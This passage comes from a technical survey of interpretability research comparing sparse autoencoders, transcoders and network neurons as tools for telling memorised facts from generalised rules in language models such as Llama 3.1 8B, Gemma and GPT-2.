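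Lindsey and colleagues compared the two designs on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the same number of parameters in each. At equal L0, the mixtures had clearly lower reconstruction error. Even the smallest mixtures beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, which had 32 times as many parameters and trained for 32 times as many steps. The largest transcoders had about 10 million latents. Transcoders seemed to be approaching a limit as they grew, though the researchers say poor tuning could be the cause.

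Comparing the two at equal L0 favours the transforms, however. Each active transcoder latent writes in one direction, while the transforms had ranks from 32 to 512. Ten active transforms can do much more than ten active latents, but there is also more to interpret in them. Lindsey and colleagues found it fairly easy to say when a transform is active (one responds to full stops, another to Spanish text) but harder to say what it does.

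The team also measured faithfulness by comparing Jacobians, which record how a layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. These results come from the 18-layer research model, because the team had not yet run the analysis on Haiku. At equal L0, the mixtures matched the real layer more closely than the transcoders did. The transcoders' match worsened as they got larger, while the mixtures' match was more stable.

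The transforms' higher ranks partly explain the difference in the match. The decline with size is more worrying for anyone who hopes that a large enough transcoder will reveal the network's own parts. Lindsey and colleagues call all of this a preliminary update on an unfinished method.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

A model can represent values as a circle without computing by rotation. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months as a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle.

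They showed this by copying part of the model's layer 18 activity from the question about August into an ordinary addition prompt, which made the model answer 14. Across questions about months, such transfers produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The transfer often gave the right sum even for questions the model gets wrong, like "twenty months after October". In those cases, the general skill of adding had worked, but the model failed to convert the sum, 30, into a month.

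Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. The network uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum's position on a circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Periods of 2 and 5 are enough to determine the last digit. For example, 14 is even and 4 more than a multiple of 5, and only numbers ending in 4 are both. These are the network's own neurons, so the periodic pattern can't be an artefact of a dictionary.

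Llama's neurons can also compute functions that ordinary latents can't, because each neuron is gated, which means that it multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a nonlinear function called SiLU. If two inputs, a and b, are each 1 or −1, and both weighted sums are a + b, the neuron's value is about 3.5 when both inputs are 1, about 0.5 when both are −1, and 0 when they differ. An ordinary latent can't be active on both matching pairs and inactive on both mixed pairs, by the same argument as for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. A transcoder might therefore need several latents to do what one gated neuron does.

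Shabalin and Piotrowski applied three transcoders to this layer and selected the latents that write mainly to the small subspace where the 28 neurons write their results. This gave 50, 48 and 87 latents. Most resembled individual neurons, so the transcoders had not split the addition into a hundred digit pairs. In the wider of the two publicly released transcoders, which has 131,072 latents, 63 of the 87 selected latents closely matched a neuron's output direction. Over the grid of sums, their activity had an average correlation of 0.78 with that of the matching neurons.

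They then subtracted the contributions of different groups from the layer's output and tested the model's addition:

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 94.3% |
| the 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| all 87 latents | 30.6% |
| the 63 latents that match neurons | 75.2% |
| the other 24 latents | no noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the other 24 latents are artefacts of incomplete training, and only ten of them were active on addition prompts. But removing the 63 lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, while removing all 87 lowers it by 64, so the 24 must matter a good deal once the others are gone. Perhaps both groups describe the output of the same neurons, and removing one group leaves enough of that output for most sums.

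It is unclear why addition looks like a table of digit pairs in Haiku and a set of repeating patterns in Llama. The difference could come from the models or from the tools, since Haiku was studied with a cross-layer transcoder and Llama with transcoders that each approximate a single layer. Fitting both kinds of transcoder to Llama 3.1 8B and running the same grid of sums would show whether the lookup table comes from the cross-layer design. Outside researchers could run this comparison with Anthropic's open-source library for finding circuits, but they couldn't repeat it on Haiku because its weights are private.

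## Recovering known features from trained networks

Nobody has a list of the parts that Haiku uses, so it is hard to tell whether a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" reflects a part of Haiku or is an artefact of its transcoder. Researchers have something to check latents against in other language models. One group trained a small model whose MLP layers have known parts, and others have compared latents with the neurons of ordinary models.

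### An MLP layer as a memory

Both approaches treat an MLP layer as a key-value memory. Each neuron has a key (its input weights, which determine the patterns that activate it) and a value (its output weights, the vector it writes). Leaving out constants, the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ φ(k_i · x) v_i

where k_i and v_i are the key and value of neuron i, and φ is the layer's nonlinear function. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, credit this view to a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues and point out that an SAE computes the same kind of sum. So does a transcoder, with encoder directions as keys and decoder directions as values, which means that one can compare its pairs with the layer's own.

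A key-value pair in this memory isn't necessarily a memorised item. A neuron whose key matches "Michael Jordan" and whose value raises "basketball" would store a fact about one person. A neuron that fires on "made sure" and raises "to" has the same form but is useful in any number of new sentences. A fact may also have no neuron of its own. In the hand-built layers of Garcia and colleagues, every neuron was random and each fact was stored only in the sum over all of them.

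### A language model with known keys and values

The model in *Sparse Transformer* has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons and sets all but the 8 most active to zero on each token. Each MLP layer's output is therefore a sum of at most 8 values, and anyone can read the keys and values from the weights.

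These neurons are also unusually easy to describe. One fires when a character has "learned a lesson", and another when the text mentions loud noises. To test this, GPT-4o-mini described each neuron based on the text that activated it most, then used the description to judge which of 20 other passages would activate it. It scored 86.6% on the sparse model's neurons, compared with 60.5% on those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 66.7% on those of an ordinary model with equally wide layers. Guessing would score 50%.

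For the middle layer, the researchers trained an SAE to reconstruct the layer's output and a transcoder to predict the same output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents with 8 active per token, the same as the layer, so they had room for every true value. The researchers scored each one by finding the latent with the highest cosine similarity to each true vector, then averaging those similarities over all the neurons.

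| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.038 | 0.01 |
| Similarity to the true values | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Similarity to the true keys | not applicable | 0.564 |

(The SAE never receives the layer's input, so it has no directions to compare with the keys.)

The transcoder has exactly the same form as the layer, down to the 8 active units, which could explain why it did better. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 4 and 16 active latents and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, using three random starts each time. The transcoder was better on every measure in every set-up, and its similarities to the true values were at least 1.5 times as high as the SAE's. This is good evidence that predicting a layer's computation recovers more of its parts than reconstructing its output does, at least when the layer is sparse.

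### What the similarities leave unrecovered

The transcoder, the better of the two tools, still recovers the true value vectors only partially. Its cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so a latent scaled as well as possible accounts for only half of the true vector's squared length (0.709² ≈ 0.50). The SAE's similarity of 0.465 corresponds to an angle of 62° and a share of 22%, and the figures for the transcoder's keys are 56° and 32%. Chance alone would give a similarity of about 0.24, which is how close the best of 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions comes to any given vector.

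The transcoder reached this half-recovery with an error of only 1%, although a copy of the layer's own weights would have had no error. Merging neurons into one latent could produce both results. Suppose two neurons with values (1, 0) and (0, 1) nearly always fire together and equally strongly. A single latent that writes in the direction (1, 1) can replace both with almost no error, and its similarity to each true value is 0.71. A dictionary made entirely of such mergers would score about the same as the transcoder. This doesn't prove that mergers are the cause, because a perfect match for half of the neurons and a similarity of 0.42 for the rest would give about the same average.

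The scores also treat keys and values separately. The latent closest to a neuron's key may not be the one closest to its value, so a dictionary could match every vector and still pair them wrongly. This matters for stored facts, which depend on the pairing. For example, a latent that joined the key for "Michael Jordan" to the value for "baseball" would match two true vectors but encode the wrong sport for Jordan.

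The testbed does not label any pair as memorised or general. One neuron in its last layer fires on "sure" in sentences such as "From that day on, Lily made sure", and its value promotes "to". By the definition used here, this neuron generalises, though narrowly, because it fires for different characters in different stories and "to" would often be right in a story the model has never seen. It might still look like a memorised phrase, since such sentences are common in TinyStories.

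Labels would be fairly easy to add, since the model is small. One could plant random strings in some of the training stories, retrain the model until it completes them, find the neurons responsible, and check whether a transcoder recovers those neurons as well as it recovers the others. There is some reason to expect that it would recover them less well. In a related experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new MLP layers to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, using the same design as the original. Even in an imitation as wide as the original, only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match. A neuron's average activity was the best predictor they found of whether it had a match. In a random pair of one matched and one unmatched neuron, the matched one was more active 73% of the time, rising to 94% for an imitation one-eighth as wide. A neuron that serves one memorised string is hardly ever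 active, so it would be among the most likely to be missed.

Both tools may perform better on this testbed than on ordinary layers, which are much less tidy. *Sparse Transformer* shows this by training an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each new neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One new neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". If ordinary language models compress their features in this way, their neurons match their true features only imperfectly.

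### Latents that match single neurons

Neurons are the only parts of an ordinary layer that we know to exist, so Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for them among the latents of 13 openly available transcoders. These were trained on models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. All of the models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the input. Such a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each case has its own key, roughly the sum or the difference of the two sets of weights. Each neuron therefore counts as two possible features, whose values point in opposite directions.

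A latent matches a neuron if its encoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the neuron's key and its decoder direction has a similarity above 0.6 with the same neuron's value. Some analyses use a threshold of 0.7. Requiring both matches tests whether the latent pairs the key with the correct value. Chance matches are practically impossible, since two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

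The table gives the results for six of the transcoders at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Latents in the layer | Latents that match a neuron | Their share of all latent activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 164,000 | 8.0% | 56.1% |
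| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

The matching latents are a minority of each dictionary but fire much more often than the others. Their number rises with the size of the Gemma model because larger models have more neurons, while the dictionaries all have the same width. The figures depend on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of the layers, the matching latents in Gemma 3 27B fall to 17.7% of all latents and 55% of activations.

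Ye and colleagues found far fewer matches in a transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, where only 3.2% of the 16,384 latents matched a neuron and 66% were unlike any neuron. The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues required a similarity of 0.9, compared only the decoder directions and did not weight latents by how often they fire.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the matching latents alone agree with the layer's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder does, with a similarity of about 0.3. The other latents have a similarity of about 0.05 in that layer, and usually about 0.1 across the Gemma 3 transcoders. In later layers, using the layer's own most active neurons, in the same number as the active latents, gives a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

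A small calculation suggests that the unmatched latents don't score badly just because each combines several neurons. Take two active neurons whose combined Jacobian is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. A latent that copies one neuron contributes a matrix with a single 1 on the diagonal, which has a similarity of 0.71 to the identity. A latent that merges both contributes ½ in all four positions, and its similarity is also 0.71. Merging neurons that are active together therefore does not lower the score. A better explanation is that the low-scoring latents respond in directions where the layer doesn't. However, the calculation assumes perpendicular neurons, which real ones are not, and the Jacobian only covers small changes to the input.

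The conclusion that only latents matching a neuron reliably survive retraining fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders fairly well. Many of the other latents in these transcoders had barely moved from their random starting directions. But the researchers also trained transcoders with JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Of the 262,000 latents in one of these, about 67,000 recurred in a second run, but only 13,000 matched a neuron. So tens of thousands of latents are stable without corresponding to any single neuron, and nobody has explained what they are.

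### From a neuron to a stored fact

When a latent matches a neuron, as most of the addition latents in Llama 3.1 8B do, it almost certainly reflects something in the network, and researchers can ablate the neuron instead of relying on the transcoder.

A latent that matches a neuron can make the neuron look more specialised than it is, so a match does not show whether the neuron memorises. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, matching latents typically fire only about a third as often as their neurons. A latent that appears to respond to one athlete might fire only on the strongest activations of a neuron that also responds to other people or to something unrelated. One would have to check the neuron's weaker activations before calling it a memory of that athlete. Even a neuron that responded to only one athlete might contribute little to recalling the athlete's sport, since Pythia seems to spread that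 recall across many neurons.

Matches are also scarcer in the earlier layers of the main Gemma 3 4B transcoders, where matching latents account for 22% of activations in the first half of the layers and 53% in the second. We would most want matches in the layers where facts are looked up, and in Pythia, athletes' sports are looked up in early layers. Pythia may be organised differently from Gemma, but a transcoder trained on a fact-lookup layer could well consist mostly of latents that are hard to check.

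Some of those latents probably usefully combine a few neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three mixed neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One of the transcoders has latents that fire only on "red". Four neurons together reproduce the decoder direction of one such latent with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest neuron alone. A memorised fact could be spread over neurons in the same way, and a latent that combined those neurons would be a helpful description even though it matched no single neuron.

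Other narrow latents depend on how the dictionary was trained. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. The text that most activated the chosen latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for the chosen neuron. Eight neurons together could detect the phrases almost as well as eight latents, so the information was in the layer, but no single neuron was specific to a phrase.

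They then tried two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B. The proportion of latents devoted to single phrases was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from small parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole. The language model was the same, so the number of such latents can't be a measure of how many phrases it has memorised.

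### Why interpretable latents may not be the right ones

Most comparisons of SAEs and transcoders have measured how easy the latents are to interpret, because the true keys and values are rarely available. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples. The model then used the explanation in two tests on new text. In detection, it predicted whether a passage activates the latent, and in fuzzing, it predicted whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

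They also introduced the skip transcoder, which computes

y′ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

The extra matrix W_skip handles the part of the layer's computation that is the same linear operation on every input. This compensates for the small number of active latents, which can write in only a few directions. W_skip can't distinguish Michael Jordan from Michael Duncan on its own, because a linear map only adds up the evidence from the first name and the surname, so the latents still have to do lookups of that kind.

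These are the results for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time:

| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Increase in the model's loss when replacing the layer's output | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The plain transcoder's latents were much easier to explain than the SAE's, although the transcoder disturbed the model's predictions slightly more. Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures in all the models tested, so Paulo and colleagues recommended them over SAEs for MLP layers. The advantage was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where the fuzzing score rose from 80.5% to 84.6%.

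Ye and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders with the network's own neurons. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average explanation score was 0.782 for an SAE, 0.790 for a transcoder and 0.710 for neurons. Counting only the ten most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' score to 0.772. Neurons in a network with random weights still scored 0.679, so a high score is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

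One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from:

| | Stands for a concept | Fires on a surface pattern | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 9 | 6 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 11 | 16 | 23 |

The transcoder had the most interpretable latents, but most of its lead came from latents that fire on surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. With one rater and 50 units of each kind, the small differences in the number of concepts mean little.

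These scores can't show whether a tool has recovered the layer's real parts, because they are based only on the text on which a unit fires. If every decoder direction in a transcoder were replaced with a random vector, each latent would get the same explanation and score, but the transcoder would no longer imitate the layer. Conversely, the neurons that the rater couldn't interpret are still real parts of Gemma. Matching a neuron also made little difference to a latent's rating. In separate samples, 16 of the transcoder latents that matched neurons stood for a concept, as did 14 of those that were unlike any neuron.

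Olah's datapoint feature would score very well on an interpretability test, since "fires on p" explains it completely, but the target network contains no such feature. Any latent that fires on one name or phrase is similarly easy to explain. Researchers who choose between dictionaries by interpretability score may therefore favour those with more single-item latents, making the network look as if it had memorised more than it has.

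## Token-sequence features in autoencoders for GPT-2 small

Many latents in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, fire on a single token or a short run of tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue that these latents mainly show which sequences were common in the SAE's own training text, though they could easily be mistaken for a list of what the model has memorised. Of the first 21 latents for layer 8, Dooms and Wilhelm found that 9 fired on one word or fragment, such as "told", and 4 on a small group, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Most of the other 8 responded to pairs of tokens or depended on earlier text.

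### Why common sequences get latents

An SAE's training loss is an average over tokens, so a latent for a common pattern lowers it more than an equally accurate latent for a rare one. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many short sequences are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one.

The last few tokens also determine much of the vector that the SAE reconstructs. Dooms and Wilhelm found that cutting a prompt to its last three tokens generally left GPT-2's vectors pointing in a similar direction. They also compared the vector at the end of a full prompt with the vectors for single tokens on their own. The prompt's last token was the closest match more than 20% of the time, even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

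Suppose the vector for "bank" is (3, 0) on its own, (3, 1) in "river bank" and (3, −1) in "central bank". A latent that writes (3, 0) on every "bank" reduces the squared error in either phrase from 10 to 1, leaving the last unit for latents that distinguish the two meanings. If one token in 10,000 is "bank", this latent lowers the average loss by 0.0009. A latent that removed 100 units of error on one token in a million would lower it by 0.0001.

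RES-JB fits this account, since more common tokens had lower reconstruction error in layers 5, 8 and 11, and common sequences activated fewer latents. Dooms and Wilhelm conclude that the SAE effectively memorises the most common tokens. The suggested cause is repetition in the SAE's training data, as with Olah's datapoint features in transcoders. But these tokens were also more common in GPT-2's own training data, and GPT-2 may represent them in a way that is easier to reconstruct. Training several SAEs on the same network with different token frequencies would distinguish between the two explanations.

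### What the 76% counts

In layer 8, 76% of the latents fire on at least one token when GPT-2 receives only that token after the start-of-text marker. This criterion is loose, since a latent for medicine in general might also fire on the lone word "hospital", so Dooms and Wilhelm also tried to predict which tokens activate each latent. Within the 76%, their prediction matched the strongest token for 39% of latents and at least one token for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of all latents. They separately estimate that 35% to 45% of latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs, so some must do both. A minority did not fire on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to have more interesting meanings.

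In a series of SAEs for this layer, each latent activated strongly on fewer tokens as the dictionary grew, which is another case of feature splitting.

A latent for "told" would be poor evidence of memorisation, like the context-free latents in Pythia-410M. A latent for "New York" is more ambiguous, because it could fire on the same text whether GPT-2 has learned something about the city or an attention head has only copied information about "New" to the next position.

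### A separate table for tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give every token its own vector in a lookup table and add that vector to the reconstruction:

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec + T(t)

The current token is t, and T(t) is its vector. Training adjusts T(t) from an initial value based on GPT-2's vector for the token alone. The encoder works as before. For "bank", the table can supply (3, 0), so the latents only have to add (0, 1) or (0, −1).

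These tokenised SAEs matched the reconstruction error of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded strongly to any single token. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 76%, because it excludes weaker responses and the SAEs' training differed in other ways. Still, as with the two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B, the number of narrow latents depended on the tool, so it can't measure what the model memorised.

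To find out what the remaining latents represent, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 from each SAE on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE each came from. The table raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for the original kind of SAE. But RES-JB scored 2.5 without a table, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary.

Some of the remaining latents fire on health hazards, on the colon in a time of day or on the full names of famous people. Another fires only when the current token has already appeared in the prompt. It could serve a general rule, because any token can be repeated, including one that GPT-2 never saw repeated in training. The latent for famous names could just as well help to recall memorised facts. Others fire on fixed phrases such as "shown that" and "found that", which remain because the table covers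 only single tokens.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has memorised nothing and learned no rules, so it is a useful control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In one version they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another they kept the trained vectors for the tokens and randomised everything else. They also used Pythia's weights from before training. Finally, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

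They then had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE and scored the explanations with the fuzzing test. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance. In the smallest models, however, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones.

A likely reason is that a token enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers don't erase this consistency. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers preserved the sparse structure of their input and sometimes seemed to sharpen it. So an SAE can find a latent for "told" in a network that has learned nothing about the word.

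Latents from trained and randomised networks differed in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if all of a latent's activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in randomised ones, whose latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. Because such latents appear even in untrained networks, they are the weakest evidence that the weights have stored anything. The broader latents in the later layers of trained networks are better evidence of learning, although a latent can be broad without contributing to a rule that works on unseen inputs. SAEs may still find more in trained networks than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores fail to show it.

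### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. It first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial vectors with 100 entries. Each vector was a sum of about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. In the more realistic of two versions, the most common directions were active in about 1 vector in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000.

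All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in these vectors. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the directions because the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity. The direction for a fact about one athlete would be among the rare ones. Rarity doesn't fully explain the missed directions, because when all the directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them and the other three still recovered almost none.

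Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with three restricted kinds. One had decoder directions frozen at random values, and another had a frozen random encoder. In the least restricted kind, decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72. The causal editing test swaps some latents' values to change one fact and leave others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

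A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction can combine 0.8 times its random start with 0.6 times any perpendicular unit direction. The completely frozen decoder is therefore a stricter baseline, and it did clearly worse than the fully trained SAE. It accounted for 58% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

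Even so, the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE's accuracy of 0.70 in one test of whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as a profession or the topic of a news story. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Finding one that picks out basketball players would therefore be weak evidence of how the model stores their sport. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and they did not test transcoders.

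### Other random starts and more data

Checking whether another SAE trained on the same network finds the same latent may help show whether that latent reflects something the network learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of its match. In Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had a larger dictionary. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents had good explanations, so a latent with a clear meaning won't necessarily recur in another SAE.

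In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, perhaps partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Most latents were either stable, recurring in nearly every run, or unstable, recurring in almost none. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned a substring (a fragment of a word or string) in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Unstable latents also fired less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate. This still damaged GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable latents did.

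Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of the vector space in each run, so they weren't pure noise. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (1, 2, 2)/3, (2, 1, −2)/3 and (2, −2, 1)/3. The directions in each set are perpendicular to one another and together can describe every vector in three dimensions. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no pair counts as a match. The network may well use something in the region that the unstable latents cover, although no single latent there should be called its feature.

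More training data also changes the latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with otherwise similar ones trained on 500 million. These are the shares of latents in Gemma 2 2B that had a match in the larger run, by Paulo and Belrose's criterion:

| Type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
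|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK (a TopK variant) | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction at 25 to 50 million tokens was already close to its level at 500 million, so good reconstruction doesn't mean the individual latents have settled. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, both latents have the same position in the dictionary. This suggests that the SAEs shared their starting weights, and different starting weights might have produced fewer matches.

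Ghosh and colleagues also selected training vectors that were far apart instead of choosing them at random. With the language model unchanged, this usually raised interpretability scores and worsened reconstruction. This experiment is close to the test of altered token frequencies, but they didn't count single-token latents.

A latent that recurs across training runs is unlikely to be an accident of one run. It can still reflect the data, because Gerasimov and colleagues used the same text in every run, and some of their stable latents were for single words. It is therefore reasonable to require that a latent recur before studying it, but recurrence can't show whether the model has learned the corresponding feature.

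### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025 a group of interpretability researchers argued that these problems have a deeper cause. Because an SAE is trained only on the vectors from one layer, it tends to find features that help describe those vectors (features of the activations). These may differ from the features the network uses in its computations (features of the model).

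For example, a network may receive two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve but treat them as unrelated. The curve in the data still shapes the vectors in every layer, so an SAE may use many latents to represent it. These latents can carry accurate information that the network never uses.

The argument bears most directly on memorisation when inputs combine several properties. Take ten colours and ten shapes, each with its own direction of length 1, all at right angles. The vector for a red square is the sum of the red direction and the square direction. An SAE can describe the 100 combinations perfectly in two ways:

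| | One latent per combination | Separate latents for colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 100 | 20 |
| Active on each input | 1 | 2 |
| Total activity on each input, with decoder directions of length 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Latents needed with ten sizes as well | 1,000 | 30 |

Both solutions have zero error, so the sparsity penalty favours the 100 combined latents for any λ > 0. That solution requires a dictionary with at least 100 latents. If later layers read colour and shape independently, the network has a compositional rule, but the SAE represents it as 100 stored pairs.

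Unseen combinations would reveal the difference. Suppose red squares are missing from the training data of both the network and the SAE. A combined latent can have an encoder direction equal to the sum of its colour and shape directions and an offset of −1, so its activity on its own combination is 2 − 1 = 1. On a red square, the latents for "red circle" and "blue square" both get 1 − 1 = 0. None of the 99 latents activates, so the SAE reconstructs nothing. The dictionary has therefore memorised the combinations in its training data, while the network has generalised, because its later layers can still read both "red" and "square".

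The group acknowledged that the penalty doesn't always favour combinations. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, and each combined latent fired whenever both of its properties were present, nine combined latents would be active, compared with six separate ones. The network might still use the combined features, despite the higher count, if they suited its later computations better.

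### Can interventions settle it?

One reply was that researchers can change a feature inside the network and see whether the output changes as expected. This can expose a feature that the network doesn't use, such as the curve. It is less helpful with "red square", because removing that latent's direction disrupts both colour and shape, which would also happen if the network had a unit for red squares. Researchers would learn more by removing only the red direction and checking whether the network still identifies the shape.

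Defenders of the argument accepted that interventions provide some evidence, but asked how anyone would know the correct output after one. They also doubted that interventions could distinguish the model's own feature from a direction close to it. Korznikov and colleagues' editing scores support this caution, since even SAEs with random decoder directions had some success at changing one fact without changing others.

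Another reply was that both descriptions can be useful. Knowing that a layer represents red squares is valuable even if the network handles red and square separately, and researchers could later work out the separate parts from their effects on the output. The group answered that the same defence would apply to the network's own neurons, which describe the vectors with no error. If researchers have to study the later computation to find the model's features, looking at the vectors alone isn't enough.

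The critic replied that people can understand "red square" much more easily than a list of neuron values. This is a fair defence of using SAEs to find out what information a layer contains. It is a much weaker defence of using them to separate memorisation from generalisation, because the two descriptions of the coloured shapes differ in whether they show a table or a rule.

The group regarded transcoders as a step in the right direction because they use information about what a layer does, but agreed that ordinary transcoders have similar problems. If an MLP layer only rotates the vectors for coloured shapes, a transcoder can still use one fewer active latent on every input by learning a latent for "red square" and writing its rotated version. The researchers were therefore also trying to break up the network's weights directly, without first decomposing its activations.

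## Known entities and answerable questions in Gemma 2

Testing a latent on inputs other than those used to find it helps check what it means. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found SAE latents in Gemma 2 that separate names the model has learned about from names it hasn't. The same latents make this distinction for basketball players, films, cities and songs. Latents that separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones transfer much less reliably.

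### Choosing latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 names from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete facts about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. The labels are slightly noisy, because a model can guess some facts, such as a city's country, without knowing the city.

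They used a public set of SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 to record which latents were active at the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for known names is the share of known names on which it fires minus the share of unknown names on which it fires. The score for unknown names reverses the subtraction.

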